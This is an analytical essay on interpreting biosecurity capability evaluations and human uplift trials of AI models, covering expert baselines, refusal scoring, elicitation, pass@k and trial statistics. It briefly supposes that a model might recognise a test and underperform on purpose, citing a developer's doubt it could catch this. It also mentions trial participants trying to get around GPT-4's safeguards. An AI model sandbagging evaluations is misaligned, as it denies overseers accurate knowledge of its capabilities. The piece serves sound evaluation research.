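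OpenAI's expert consensus score of 80% on tacit knowledge is hard to interpret without knowing the number of experts, because it could come from a few excellent scientists or many average ones. A consensus score is a suitable baseline for claims about what a field knows collectively, but an individual's score is better for judging whether a model could replace one adviser.

OpenAI was already labeling its ProtocolQA threshold inconsistently in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) called the 54% score a "consensus" baseline, while Wallace and colleagues called it the 80th percentile. A reader who took 54% for a consensus score would think far fewer than one in five experts could reach it.

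### Matching formats and questions

A human baseline can mislead if the people took a different version of the test than the model did. Both experts and o3 seem to score lower on VCT when they have to pick every true statement instead of a single answer. The gpt-oss card gives an average human score of 40% on an older version, which appears to be the single-answer one, compared with 22% in the harder format.

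| o3's score | Experts' average | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| 59%, single answer | 22%, all true statements | 37 points |
| 59%, single answer | 40%, older version | 19 points |
| 44%, all true statements | 22%, all true statements | 22 points |

The mismatched comparison in the first row nearly doubles o3's lead. Reed and colleagues flagged the same kind of mismatch in one of the six tests on which they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts.

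It is even easier to use the wrong baseline for ProtocolQA, because its multiple-choice and open-ended versions have different ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses an expert baseline of 79% for the multiple-choice version, and DeepSeek-R1 scored just below it at 76.9%. Compared with the 54% expert baseline for OpenAI's open-ended version, the same score would look far better than expert.

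The people and the model may also have answered different questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam's score of 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test with an expert score of 31%, and notes that the experts answered only questions chosen for them. If those questions suited their expertise, as they did on VCT, the comparison favours the experts and may understate Beam's lead.

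SecureBio avoided the problem on VCT by comparing each model with each virologist on only the questions that virologist answered. By this measure, o3 beat 94% of the virologists. The method can also change whether a model passes a threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 33.6% on the whole test, which would pass OpenAI's 31% threshold for the 80th percentile, but SecureBio placed it at the 75th percentile on the matched questions.

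OpenAI could make its TroubleshootingBench baseline clearer in the same way. Wallace and colleagues explain that the experts and the models answered the same selection of 52 questions, one per procedure. The GPT-5.6 card describes 156 questions and doesn't mention the selection, so readers can't tell whether the model scored 48% on all 156 or on the 52.

### Whether beating experts says anything about novices

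Even a perfect expert baseline compares the model with experts, while OpenAI's High threshold is about novices. The common objection to VCT is that a novice wouldn't know enough to ask its detailed questions. SecureBio accepts this "to some degree", but replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models can help a beginner until they get stuck. VCT covers the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced help. SecureBio's reply is plausible for someone who realises they are stuck and can describe the problem, but less so for someone who thinks the experiment is going well.

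Virologists averaged 22% on VCT questions in their own specialities, yet they run successful experiments for a living. People evidently don't need a high VCT score to do virology, so a model that scores highly may not supply what novices lack. Part of the explanation for the experts' low scores is probably that working scientists have weeks rather than half an hour to solve a problem, and can repeat an experiment or ask a colleague. A novice working in secret would have fewer of these options, and so might gain more from a good adviser than a professional would.

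SecureBio has a different explanation. The correct answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse than expected at finding that consensus. Models may be good at finding it because they were trained on writing from across the field. SecureBio also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and wondered how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard of comparison. If some of the answers in the key are wrong, a better model could score lower than a worse one.

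SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues that scientists overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with each other and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words, so experts' tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. This weakens the claim that a model can't know what experts know, but it doesn't settle how much a novice's lack of manual skill matters.

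Scores from novices who had AI help are more direct evidence. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, these novices averaged 27.7% on VCT, compared with 22.2% for the experts, so at least some of the models' information reached them. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, three to six times as long as the experts, and could copy an answer without understanding it. On a test of general molecular biology, the experts scored higher, averaging 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

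The scores without AI also help to answer the complaint that VCT measures nothing real. Experts scored more than four times as high as novices in much less time, so the test measures something that people learn by becoming virologists. SecureBio could check whether they learn it in the laboratory by publishing the experts' scores alongside their years of laboratory work. If virologists with ten years of experience did no better than those with one, the test would probably be measuring book knowledge more than practical skill.

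## Checking how hard the testers tried

A low score is reassuring only if the testers made a serious effort to get a high one. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because it refused to answer, or because the testers gave it a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that readers often can't tell these explanations apart. None of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues graded in 2025 gave full details of elicitation.

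Checking how hard the testers tried matters most for the tests that OpenAI uses to argue that its models fall short of the Critical threshold. OpenAI calls its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and says that better prompting, further training, longer runs or different supporting software could all bring out more. The check matters less for high scores, because a model that solves a hard problem despite a clumsy prompt can evidently solve it.

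### Which version the testers used

Switching off a model's outer filters doesn't remove the refusals it learned in training. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 this way in April 2026, on nine tasks involving biological design software. The model refused so often on most of them that SecureBio found it hard to conclude much from the remaining runs.

Testers can avoid most of this problem by using a helpful-only variant, though it isn't always stronger. GPT-6 Astra's helpful-only variant did slightly better than the ordinary model on two of OpenAI's three new tests for Critical, but worse on the protein-function task, where it scored 0.35 and the ordinary model scored 0.40. OpenAI published both scores and used the higher one in its results table, which is sensible when the aim is to find the limit of what a model can do.

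### Three ways to score a refusal

Testers who only have a model that refuses must decide how to score refusals. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as correct. The threshold is 80%, so whether the model passed depended on the scoring rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the company reports both scores to avoid underestimating its models.

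SecureBio uses a third rule for its main scores, excluding refused questions and calculating the percentage of the rest that the model answered correctly. If refusals explain the whole gap between GPT-5.4's two scores, the model refused 18.8% of the questions and answered 81.2%. Its score under SecureBio's rule would then be 65% ÷ 81.2%, or about 80%, which is almost exactly the threshold.

Each rule for scoring refusals assumes something different about how the model would have done on the questions it refused. Counting refusals as wrong assumes it would have got them all wrong, and counting them as correct assumes it would have got them all right. Dropping them assumes it would have done as well on them as on the questions it answered.

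The choice of rule can also change which model looks most capable. Suppose three models take a test of 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score if refusals are wrong | Score if refusals are dropped | Score if refusals are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 0 | **70%** | 70% | 70% |
| B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | **75%** | 80% |
| C | 34 | 16 | 50 | 34% | 68% | **84%** |

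Every model comes first under one of the rules. Model C gets the highest score in the table, although it did worst on the questions it answered. The rule that produced that score would also give 100% to a model that refused everything.

OpenAI's July card contains a real example of this confusion. Its chart for the tacit-knowledge test shows GPT-5.4's score without the adjustment for refusals, so GPT-5.6 Terra, at 84.1%, appears to have improved by about 19 points. With the adjustment, the improvement is 0.3 points. OpenAI explains this in the text, but a reader who looked only at the chart would miss it.

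In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on unpublished laboratory procedures, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score rose to 63.5% when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI attributes such increases mostly to safety training, which made the model refuse more often, rather than to greater ability.

Leaving refused questions out of a score can also mislead, because models don't refuse questions at random. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 scored higher, but GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the questions and Opus 4 more than 90%. Opus 4's score came from fewer than one in ten questions, and those may have been the easy ones. SecureBio marks such scores on its charts. Comparing two models only on the questions both answered would be fairer.

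Some refusals contain part of the answer. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused in 23% of its runs on one ABC-Bench task, but usually still submitted something partly correct. None of the three rules describes that well, and graders would do better to score what the model provided.

Readers can sometimes work out how much the rule for scoring refusals matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the tacit-knowledge test when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as right, which corresponds to 38 right answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. To reach the 80% threshold, it would have needed to answer 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. It got 86% of the others right, so it would probably have passed unless the refused questions were much harder. OpenAI could settle this by reporting a helpful-only variant's score on the same questions.

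### Prompts, tools and time

Testers also choose what to tell a model, what tools to give it and how long to let it work. In one exercise, Anthropic had two Claude models design proteins that would attach to given targets, a common goal in drug research. It wrote the working knowledge of protein designers into a single prompt, without suggesting a solution for any particular target. The models then spent 24 to 48 hours on the designs, using open-source software. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins.

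Claude produced at least one working protein for 14 of the 15 targets that gave clear results. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, 26.7% of one model's designs and 22.6% of the other's succeeded. A tester who typed a one-line request and stopped after ten minutes might have concluded that the same models couldn't do this work. To find out how much the prompt contributed, Anthropic would have to compare these results with a run using the same tools and a bare request.

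Changes in equipment are easy to overlook. OpenAI's models seemed to stop improving on the virus-shell test between July and September, but they used different computers. GPT-5.6 Sol's had a graphics processor, which speeds up many kinds of data analysis, while GPT-6 Astra's had only an ordinary processor. Astra might have done better with Sol's equipment, but OpenAI doesn't explain the change or say whether it affected the score.

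A later success can show that a time limit was reasonable. No agent in the ReproBAIT study clearly succeeded in rebuilding the protein-design tool RFdiffusion3 in 12 hours, possibly because the limit was too short. In September, OpenAI reported that two versions of GPT-6 Astra were the first models SecureBio had tested that could generate designable proteins within the time and computing limits of "the design task". If this was the same task, success was possible within the limit, so the earlier failures are stronger evidence that those models lacked the ability.

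### More thinking and more training

GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5, but it does more computing in parallel before it answers. OpenAI (2026) generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide to the Pro version. Readers can check this for biology in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which also includes scores for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI gave this version of GPT-5.5 further training in the life sciences and offers it only to approved organisations.

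| Test | GPT-5.5 | Pro, with about ten times the computing per answer | Rosalind, with extra biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published laboratory procedures | 37.3% | 36.7% | 36.4% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 44.1% | 49.6% | 53.3% |
| Tacit knowledge | 78.3% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 53.7% | 55.3% | 51.2% |
| Protein binding, four attempts | 0.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
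| DNA design | 13.8% | 16.5% | 13.6% |

The gains were uneven, and the largest was about nine points. On the tacit-knowledge test, an improvement of roughly two questions out of 60 was enough to cross the 80% threshold. No change brought a model close to a threshold for Critical.

OpenAI also trained Rosalind not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, so fewer refusals could explain part of its improvement. This effect was probably small, because SecureBio saw no refusals from GPT-5.5 on two of the four knowledge tests and very few on the other two. SecureBio found a similar benefit from extra computing in an older model. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on a test of rare biological knowledge, against 56.2% for GPT-5.2, although the margin of error on the Pro score was 3.8 points.

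OpenAI now publishes curves showing how scores change with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers. If a curve is still rising at the highest setting, the testers probably haven't found the model's limit. If it has flattened, more thinking alone is unlikely to raise the score, though a better tool might.

### Repeated attempts

A model that fails once may succeed if it tries again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

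1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts and a 64% chance in 50. Reports often give results as "pass@k", the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@4 and pass@1 scores aren't comparable, and GPT-5.6's card uses pass@4 for protein binding but pass@1 for DNA design.

The formula fails when some problems are much harder than others. Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 problems on its first attempt. If it had a 10% chance on every problem, it would solve about 65 of them given ten attempts at each. But if it always solves the same ten problems and never solves the other 90, extra attempts won't raise its score. The first-attempt score is 10% in both cases, so testers have to run the extra attempts to find out which case is closer to the truth.

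Anthropic's protein designs show the same effect in a laboratory. Claude delivered 30 designs for each of 15 targets, and for one target all 30 failed. If every design had a 22.6% chance of working, all 30 designs for a given target would fail only about 0.05% of the time, and the chance of this happening to at least one of the 15 targets would be less than 1%. The result therefore suggests that this target was much harder than the rest.

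Extra attempts also add little if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, or if the user can't recognise the right one. For users who can't check answers, the model's most common answer is a better guide to the help they would get than its best one. OpenAI's June card used a similar measure for the tacit-knowledge test, the consensus over 32 attempts.

### A score worse than guessing

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% over four attempts on OpenAI's protein-binding test. If it had only needed to pick the one protein in five that binds to the target, random guesses would have far exceeded both that score and the 30% threshold. The scoring rule must therefore have been stricter, but OpenAI doesn't state it in the June, July or September cards.

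OpenAI didn't tell the model in its instructions how many of the five proteins attach to the target, so a likely rule is that the model had to label each one as a binder or a non-binder and get all five right. The table shows how blind strategies would do under each rule.

| Possible rule | Blind strategy | One attempt | At least one success in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the binder | Pick one at random | 20% | 59% |
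| Label all five correctly | Toss a coin for each | 3.1% | 12% |
| Label all five correctly | Call each a binder with a 20% chance | 8.2% | 29% |
| Label all five correctly | Call all five binders, or none | 0% | 0% |

Sol's 7.6% is lower than tossing a coin would score. GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra both scored 0.0%, even though one had a large computing budget and the other was OpenAI's newest model. Ignorance alone wouldn't produce scores this low, because a model that guessed sensibly would sometimes be right. A more plausible explanation is that the models usually chose the wrong number of binders.

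The design of the test makes that mistake likely. OpenAI included only candidates that were confidently predicted to bind by AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures. A model that relied on those predictions would label all five as binders and score zero every time, even if it could reliably identify the best one. A specialist would know from experience that most such designs fail in the laboratory, and might choose only one.

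The low scores could therefore come from inability, the scoring rule or weak elicitation, and we can't tell which from the published results. Anthropic's task was different, since Claude could design its own proteins instead of judging near-identical ones. But Claude's success is a reason not to treat OpenAI's result as proof that models are bad at this kind of work.

A better version would have the model rank the five candidates and measure how often it put the true binder first. Guessing would then score 20%, so 21% would show almost no skill and 60% would show a lot. OpenAI would also need a new threshold, because 30% would be only slightly better than guessing. OpenAI retired the test in September, but in July it was one of only three tests with thresholds behind the verdict on Critical. That verdict therefore had less support than "0 out of 3" suggests.

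### How much effort is enough

Testers can always try one more prompt, so someone has to decide when they should stop. One view is that they should match what a plausible attacker could do with the released product. If they had to rule out every future method, which nobody can do, no low score would ever count as evidence. Full elicitation may also overstate the danger from novices, who often don't get a model's best performance.

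The opposing view is that attackers may have months to work on a problem, can share what they learn and will have tools that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests. Connecting an old, unchanged model to better software can make it more dangerous. A model that recognised a test and underperformed on purpose could also defeat much of the testers' effort, and OpenAI wrote in September that it probably couldn't reliably catch GPT-6 Astra doing this covertly.

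How hard testers should try depends partly on who will be able to modify the model. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 can't repeat OpenAI's biology training because they don't have the necessary files. But anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that releasing one is often irreversible. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore test what further training can add. If the model will stay on the company's servers and its weights are secure, testing with prompts, tools and repeated attempts may be enough.

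Later improvements are another reason to treat scores just below a threshold as inconclusive. The Rosalind results give a rough idea of how wide the inconclusive range should be, since the extra training raised one score by nine points within two months of GPT-5.5's release. GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score on published procedures was also about nine points below the threshold, so by this standard it would be borderline rather than a clear fail.

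But neither extra computing nor biology training raised GPT-5.5's score on that test, so nine points may be too cautious there. It may be too little for other tests, because it reflects one company's methods over a few weeks, and a model can stay in use for much longer. Developers could measure the gains directly by retesting an older model with current tools whenever they evaluate a new one.

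## Reading trials of people working at a computer

*In silico* uplift trials directly test whether novices can use the information a model can provide, which testers may not learn even by drawing out all of that information themselves. Participants do the same written or computational task with or without the model. Both groups have the internet, and ideally the graders don't know who had the model. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in ability and motivation, so if they are large enough, a gap between their scores probably comes from the model.

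Few developers run these trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a survey of seven companies, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Researchers can report uplift as a difference (the model group's average score minus the control group's) or as a ratio (the model group's average divided by the control group's). The invented scores below show how far the two can diverge.

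| Internet only | With a model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 |
| 2% | 22% | 20 points | 11 |
| 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3 |

A gain of 20 percentage points is a ratio of 1.5 if the control group averaged 40%, but a ratio of 11 if it averaged 2%. A low control score also makes the ratio unstable. If ten controls average 2%, and one of them who scored zero had scored 20% instead, the average would be 4% and the ratio would fall from 11 to 5.5. A high control score limits the ratio, which can't exceed 2 if the controls average 50%. Readers therefore need both groups' scores, whichever measure the developer prefers.

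The best-known figure in this field is an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of 12 points and a ratio of about 3.4. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when successes are rare, but the gap between them grows as scores rise. If controls had been right half the time, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant 81% accuracy with a model, only 1.6 times the controls' accuracy.

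### Two trials from January 2024

OpenAI and RAND both published trials in January 2024. The models they tested are long out of date, but people still argue about small trials in the same way.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Each participant did five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. A specialist marked the answers without knowing which were written with AI help, and a second specialist checked the marks.

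On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The two groups also used different models, so the results don't show that experts gain more from AI than students do. The experts had a research version that didn't refuse requests, while the students had the ordinary GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

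In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams plan attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. According to a summary by AI CERTs, each team had three members and up to 80 hours, and specialists rated the plans' feasibility on a nine-point scale. Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance 64% of the time if the models made no difference. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack".

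### What a non-significant result leaves open

Readers disagreed about whether these results were reassuring. The news item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* described the additional risk from GPT-4 as negligible. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that OpenAI's research did not show this and should worry people more than comfort them.

Marcus was right that the trial couldn't establish safety, because it was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points and GPT-4 really raised them by 0.88 points, a single test with 25 people in each group would detect the gain only about 45% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI made 50 comparisons, covering five measures on five tasks for both experts and students. The Bonferroni correction it used divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, since 50 separate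 tests would otherwise produce two or three false alarms. If OpenAI corrected for all 50, each result had to be significant at the 0.1% level, and the trial would have had about a 5% chance of detecting the same gain.

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure. The correction for multiple comparisons guards against picking out the one significant measure afterwards. But total accuracy is the natural summary of such a trial, and OpenAI could have named it as the main measure in advance and tested it without correction. OpenAI's conclusion was more careful than the headlines, describing "at most a mild uplift" that was too small to be conclusive. It also warned that ordinary significance tests protect against false alarms, although missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

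RAND's result is also compatible with a real effect. If the p-value came from an ordinary t-test on the teams, the 95% interval for the models' effect runs from a drop of roughly 1.2 points to a gain of roughly 0.8. The control teams averaged about 3.7, so the models might have lowered scores by about a third or raised them by about a fifth. The RAND teams and OpenAI's participants worked under such different conditions that the two trials don't confirm each other.

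To claim that a model has no important effect, a researcher needs an equivalence test, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends. The researcher first states the largest gain that would be harmless, then checks whether the data rule out anything bigger. If RAND had set that limit at half a point, its trial would have failed the test, because gains of up to 0.8 points were still plausible.

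### Anthropic's trial of weapon planning

Anthropic ran a trial with Claude Opus 4 that influenced its decision to release the model under stronger safeguards. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The controls had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans with a detailed rubric.

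| Group | Average score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. Ho and Berg noticed that five times the control group's 25% score would be 125%. Anthropic doesn't say whether 100% was the maximum score, but if it was, no model could have exceeded a ratio of 4 in this trial. The 0.8 threshold would also have been out of reach if "raw uplift" means the difference between the scores, because 25% plus 80 points is 105%. The score needed to reach a given ratio also depends on how well the control group does. If the controls had averaged 10%, a model group would have needed only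 50% to reach a ratio of 5.

Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the capability. The groups were small, which supports that caution. Anthropic doesn't explain the ± figures. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.8 to about 4, with 2.8 well inside it. If they are standard errors, the interval is much wider.

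Every participant's plan also had at least one critical failure, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that 63% of the plans would have worked. Both groups would have scored zero if Deloitte had given credit only for plans without critical failures. The partial scores show that Opus 4 helped people get more of the plan right, which is useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how close anyone came to a workable plan.

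The marking scheme also made a big difference. Anthropic first reported a ratio of 2.1 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the figure for the same trial fell to 1.53 after Deloitte updated its rubric. Vaccaro and colleagues list the first result as statistically significant and the second as not significant.

They also list a later trial from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, in which the task was to reconstruct a virus. The ratios were 1.97 for Opus 4.5, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7. The newer models still had higher ratios, but Opus 4's was much lower than the 2.53 it got for weapon planning. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio partly because it has no units, which allows comparisons between tasks. These figures give reason to doubt such comparisons, since the same model can fall well short of a threshold on one task and come close to it on another.

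### Novices with up to 13 hours

Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, published a much broader trial in February 2026. Novices worked on eight sets of tasks, with time limits ranging from 90 minutes for a single question to 13 hours for a long virology project. Novices in the model condition could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4, and check one model's answers against another's.

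The novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they averaged 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, while experts averaged 31.0%. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other sets that had an expert baseline, but not on the molecular biology set.

Only ten people wrote the nearly 400 answers to the study's six sets of written questions. They alternated between working with and without models, so Zhang and colleagues compared each person with themselves. This removes the effect of differences in ability between people, but the researchers didn't randomise the order. People may have used what they learned from a model in their next task without one, which would make the uplift look smaller than it was. The larger problem is that ten people can't represent all novices, however many questions they answer.

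The researchers did randomly assign the 47 participants in the coding tasks, and about 15 people attempted each task. On the task of designing DNA fragments, the average score was 0.78 with models and 0.17 without. On the task of getting past DNA suppliers' checks, both groups scored zero, so the ratio of their scores is undefined, and readers can't tell from the trial whether the models were harmless or fell just short of helping.

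The long virology project was the only set on which models didn't help. Controls averaged 58% and the model group 53%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper describing the central method, so nobody needed a model to find it. They had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. The result suggests that a model's value depends on what the user already has. A trial that gives participants the key document will miss any uplift from finding it, while a trial with unusually poor search tools could exaggerate uplift.

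Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards barely hinder misuse. That conclusion is too strong, because an AI program looked for signs of difficulty in participants' written responses, and someone could have met a refusal without mentioning it. The program also recorded at least one AI refusal for 22% of participants in the control condition, who weren't supposed to use AI, so either its labels are unreliable or some of those participants used AI anyway.

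### When the model does better alone

The novices often scored lower than the models they were using.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions | 27.8% | 21.1% for the best, 10.7% on average |

On molecular biology, novices could have nearly doubled their scores by copying a good model's answers. Their notes suggest why they didn't. Most (83%) tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. A novice who can't judge an answer may replace a right one with a wrong one when checking it. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

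The novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the back-and-forth between person and model. Another possible explanation is that some participants found questions from the exam posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early because of this.

A trial of this kind therefore measures what particular people got out of a model on particular days. If they used it badly, a small uplift doesn't show that the model has little to offer. In interviews for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner thought that a complete beginner with AI might show little uplift but succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another distinguished between how well people use AI for a task now and how well they would use a released model after a few more years of practice. A trial measures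 current use, but developers deciding whether to release a model usually need to know how well people would use it after that practice.

The length of a trial can also affect how much uplift it finds. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants with models kept improving their scores on most task sets as they worked, while the scores of those without models hardly changed. Participants in OpenAI's 2024 trial spent only 20 to 30 minutes on each task, so a longer trial might have found more uplift, even from GPT-4.

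But the models' scores alone aren't a good estimate of the danger either, because a real novice would have to work out what to ask and when to trust the reply. Among answers that participants were 100% sure of, about 45% were correct for those using models and 35% for those without them. A person who acts on every answer they feel sure of would soon make a mistake in a project with many steps.

### Controls who use AI anyway

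In mid-2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. Only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about trials inside the companies.

A recurring worry was contamination, in which members of the control group secretly use AI and so make the model look safer than it is. One interviewee pointed out that a patient in a drug trial who doesn't get the drug probably can't obtain it elsewhere, but almost anyone can open a chatbot. Suppose people score 10% without a model and 40% with one. If a fifth of the controls cheat and do as well as the model group, the control average rises to 16%. The measured difference shrinks from 30 points to 24, and the ratio drops from 4 to 2.5.

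Precautions against cheating vary a lot. OpenAI had a supervisor watch the experts' screens in person and took away their phones. Zhang and colleagues logged every use of AI on their own platform, but couldn't rule out that people used it elsewhere. They argue that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for high scores. Practitioners also suggested lending restricted laptops to the control group, blocking AI sites on the network, and offering an "amnesty" after the trial so that people could admit to cheating without losing their pay.

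The control group can be contaminated without anyone cheating, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Zhang and colleagues told controls to switch to a view without these summaries. That gives a cleaner estimate of what AI adds, but a less realistic picture of what someone without a chatbot can do today. Researchers should report which comparison they wanted.

### Changing models, uneven users and graders

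The model can change during a trial. While designing a study, one interviewee's team noticed that what appeared to be the same public model had begun to refuse far more often, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone in the model group at the same point in their work, the trial measures the average effect of two versions. If it reaches only those who start late, differences between participants may be due to differences between versions. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. Developers could avoid the problem by guaranteeing outside researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

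Participants also differ in how well they use AI. About half of OpenAI's students used language models every day, but very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no effect of this experience on accuracy, but the groups were too small to rule one out. Researchers can measure experience beforehand and balance it between the groups, or train everyone first. The choice depends on the threat model, because results from people just taught to prompt may not apply to someone working alone, and results from untrained people may not apply to a determined attacker.

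Participants always know whether they have a model, which may affect their confidence or effort. Researchers can hide this from graders, but graders may be able to tell from the writing. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, answers written with models were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists. Longer answers can also earn marks for detail that controls found but didn't write down. OpenAI suggested this as a reason for the gain in completeness. To reduce both problems, an editor could put every answer into the same format before grading, and controls could have a template listing each kind of detail to include.

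A trial can cover only a few of the routes an attacker might take. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Another complained that it's hard to tell from a system card whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took an exam or wrote a plan.

### A proposed standard

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public evaluations of people using AI for harmful tasks and found that only OpenAI's GPT-4 study had published its data. They propose that every trial compare people alone, the model alone and people with the model. Readers could then tell whether people using the model did better or worse than the model alone. Zhang and colleagues' novices did worse on molecular biology.

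The proposal's main measure is the ratio of the model group's score to the control group's. If the controls score zero and the model group doesn't, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign that AI has given people an entirely new ability. In a small trial, this could easily happen by chance. If 5% of people can do a task without AI, there is a 60% chance that nobody in a control group of ten will succeed (0.95¹⁰). One success in the model group would then trigger the strongest possible warning.

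Larger groups would make this less likely. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. If 5% of controls succeed, a trial would need about 77 people in each group to detect a rise to 25%, and about 715 to detect a doubling to 10%. A doubling could matter a great deal if many people were trying, and a trial designed to find a fivefold increase would probably miss it.

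## Reading trials in a real laboratory

People can write a good plan at a computer and still fail to carry it out, so the most direct evidence of novice uplift comes from the very few trials in which participants do the experiments themselves. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February.

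### How Active Site ran its trial

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours.

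The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For the control group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Blocking these tools makes the comparison more relevant to OpenAI's High threshold, which compares a model with the tools of 2021. Participants in both groups could read online forums, but they could not post on them, or ask experts for advice by email or message.

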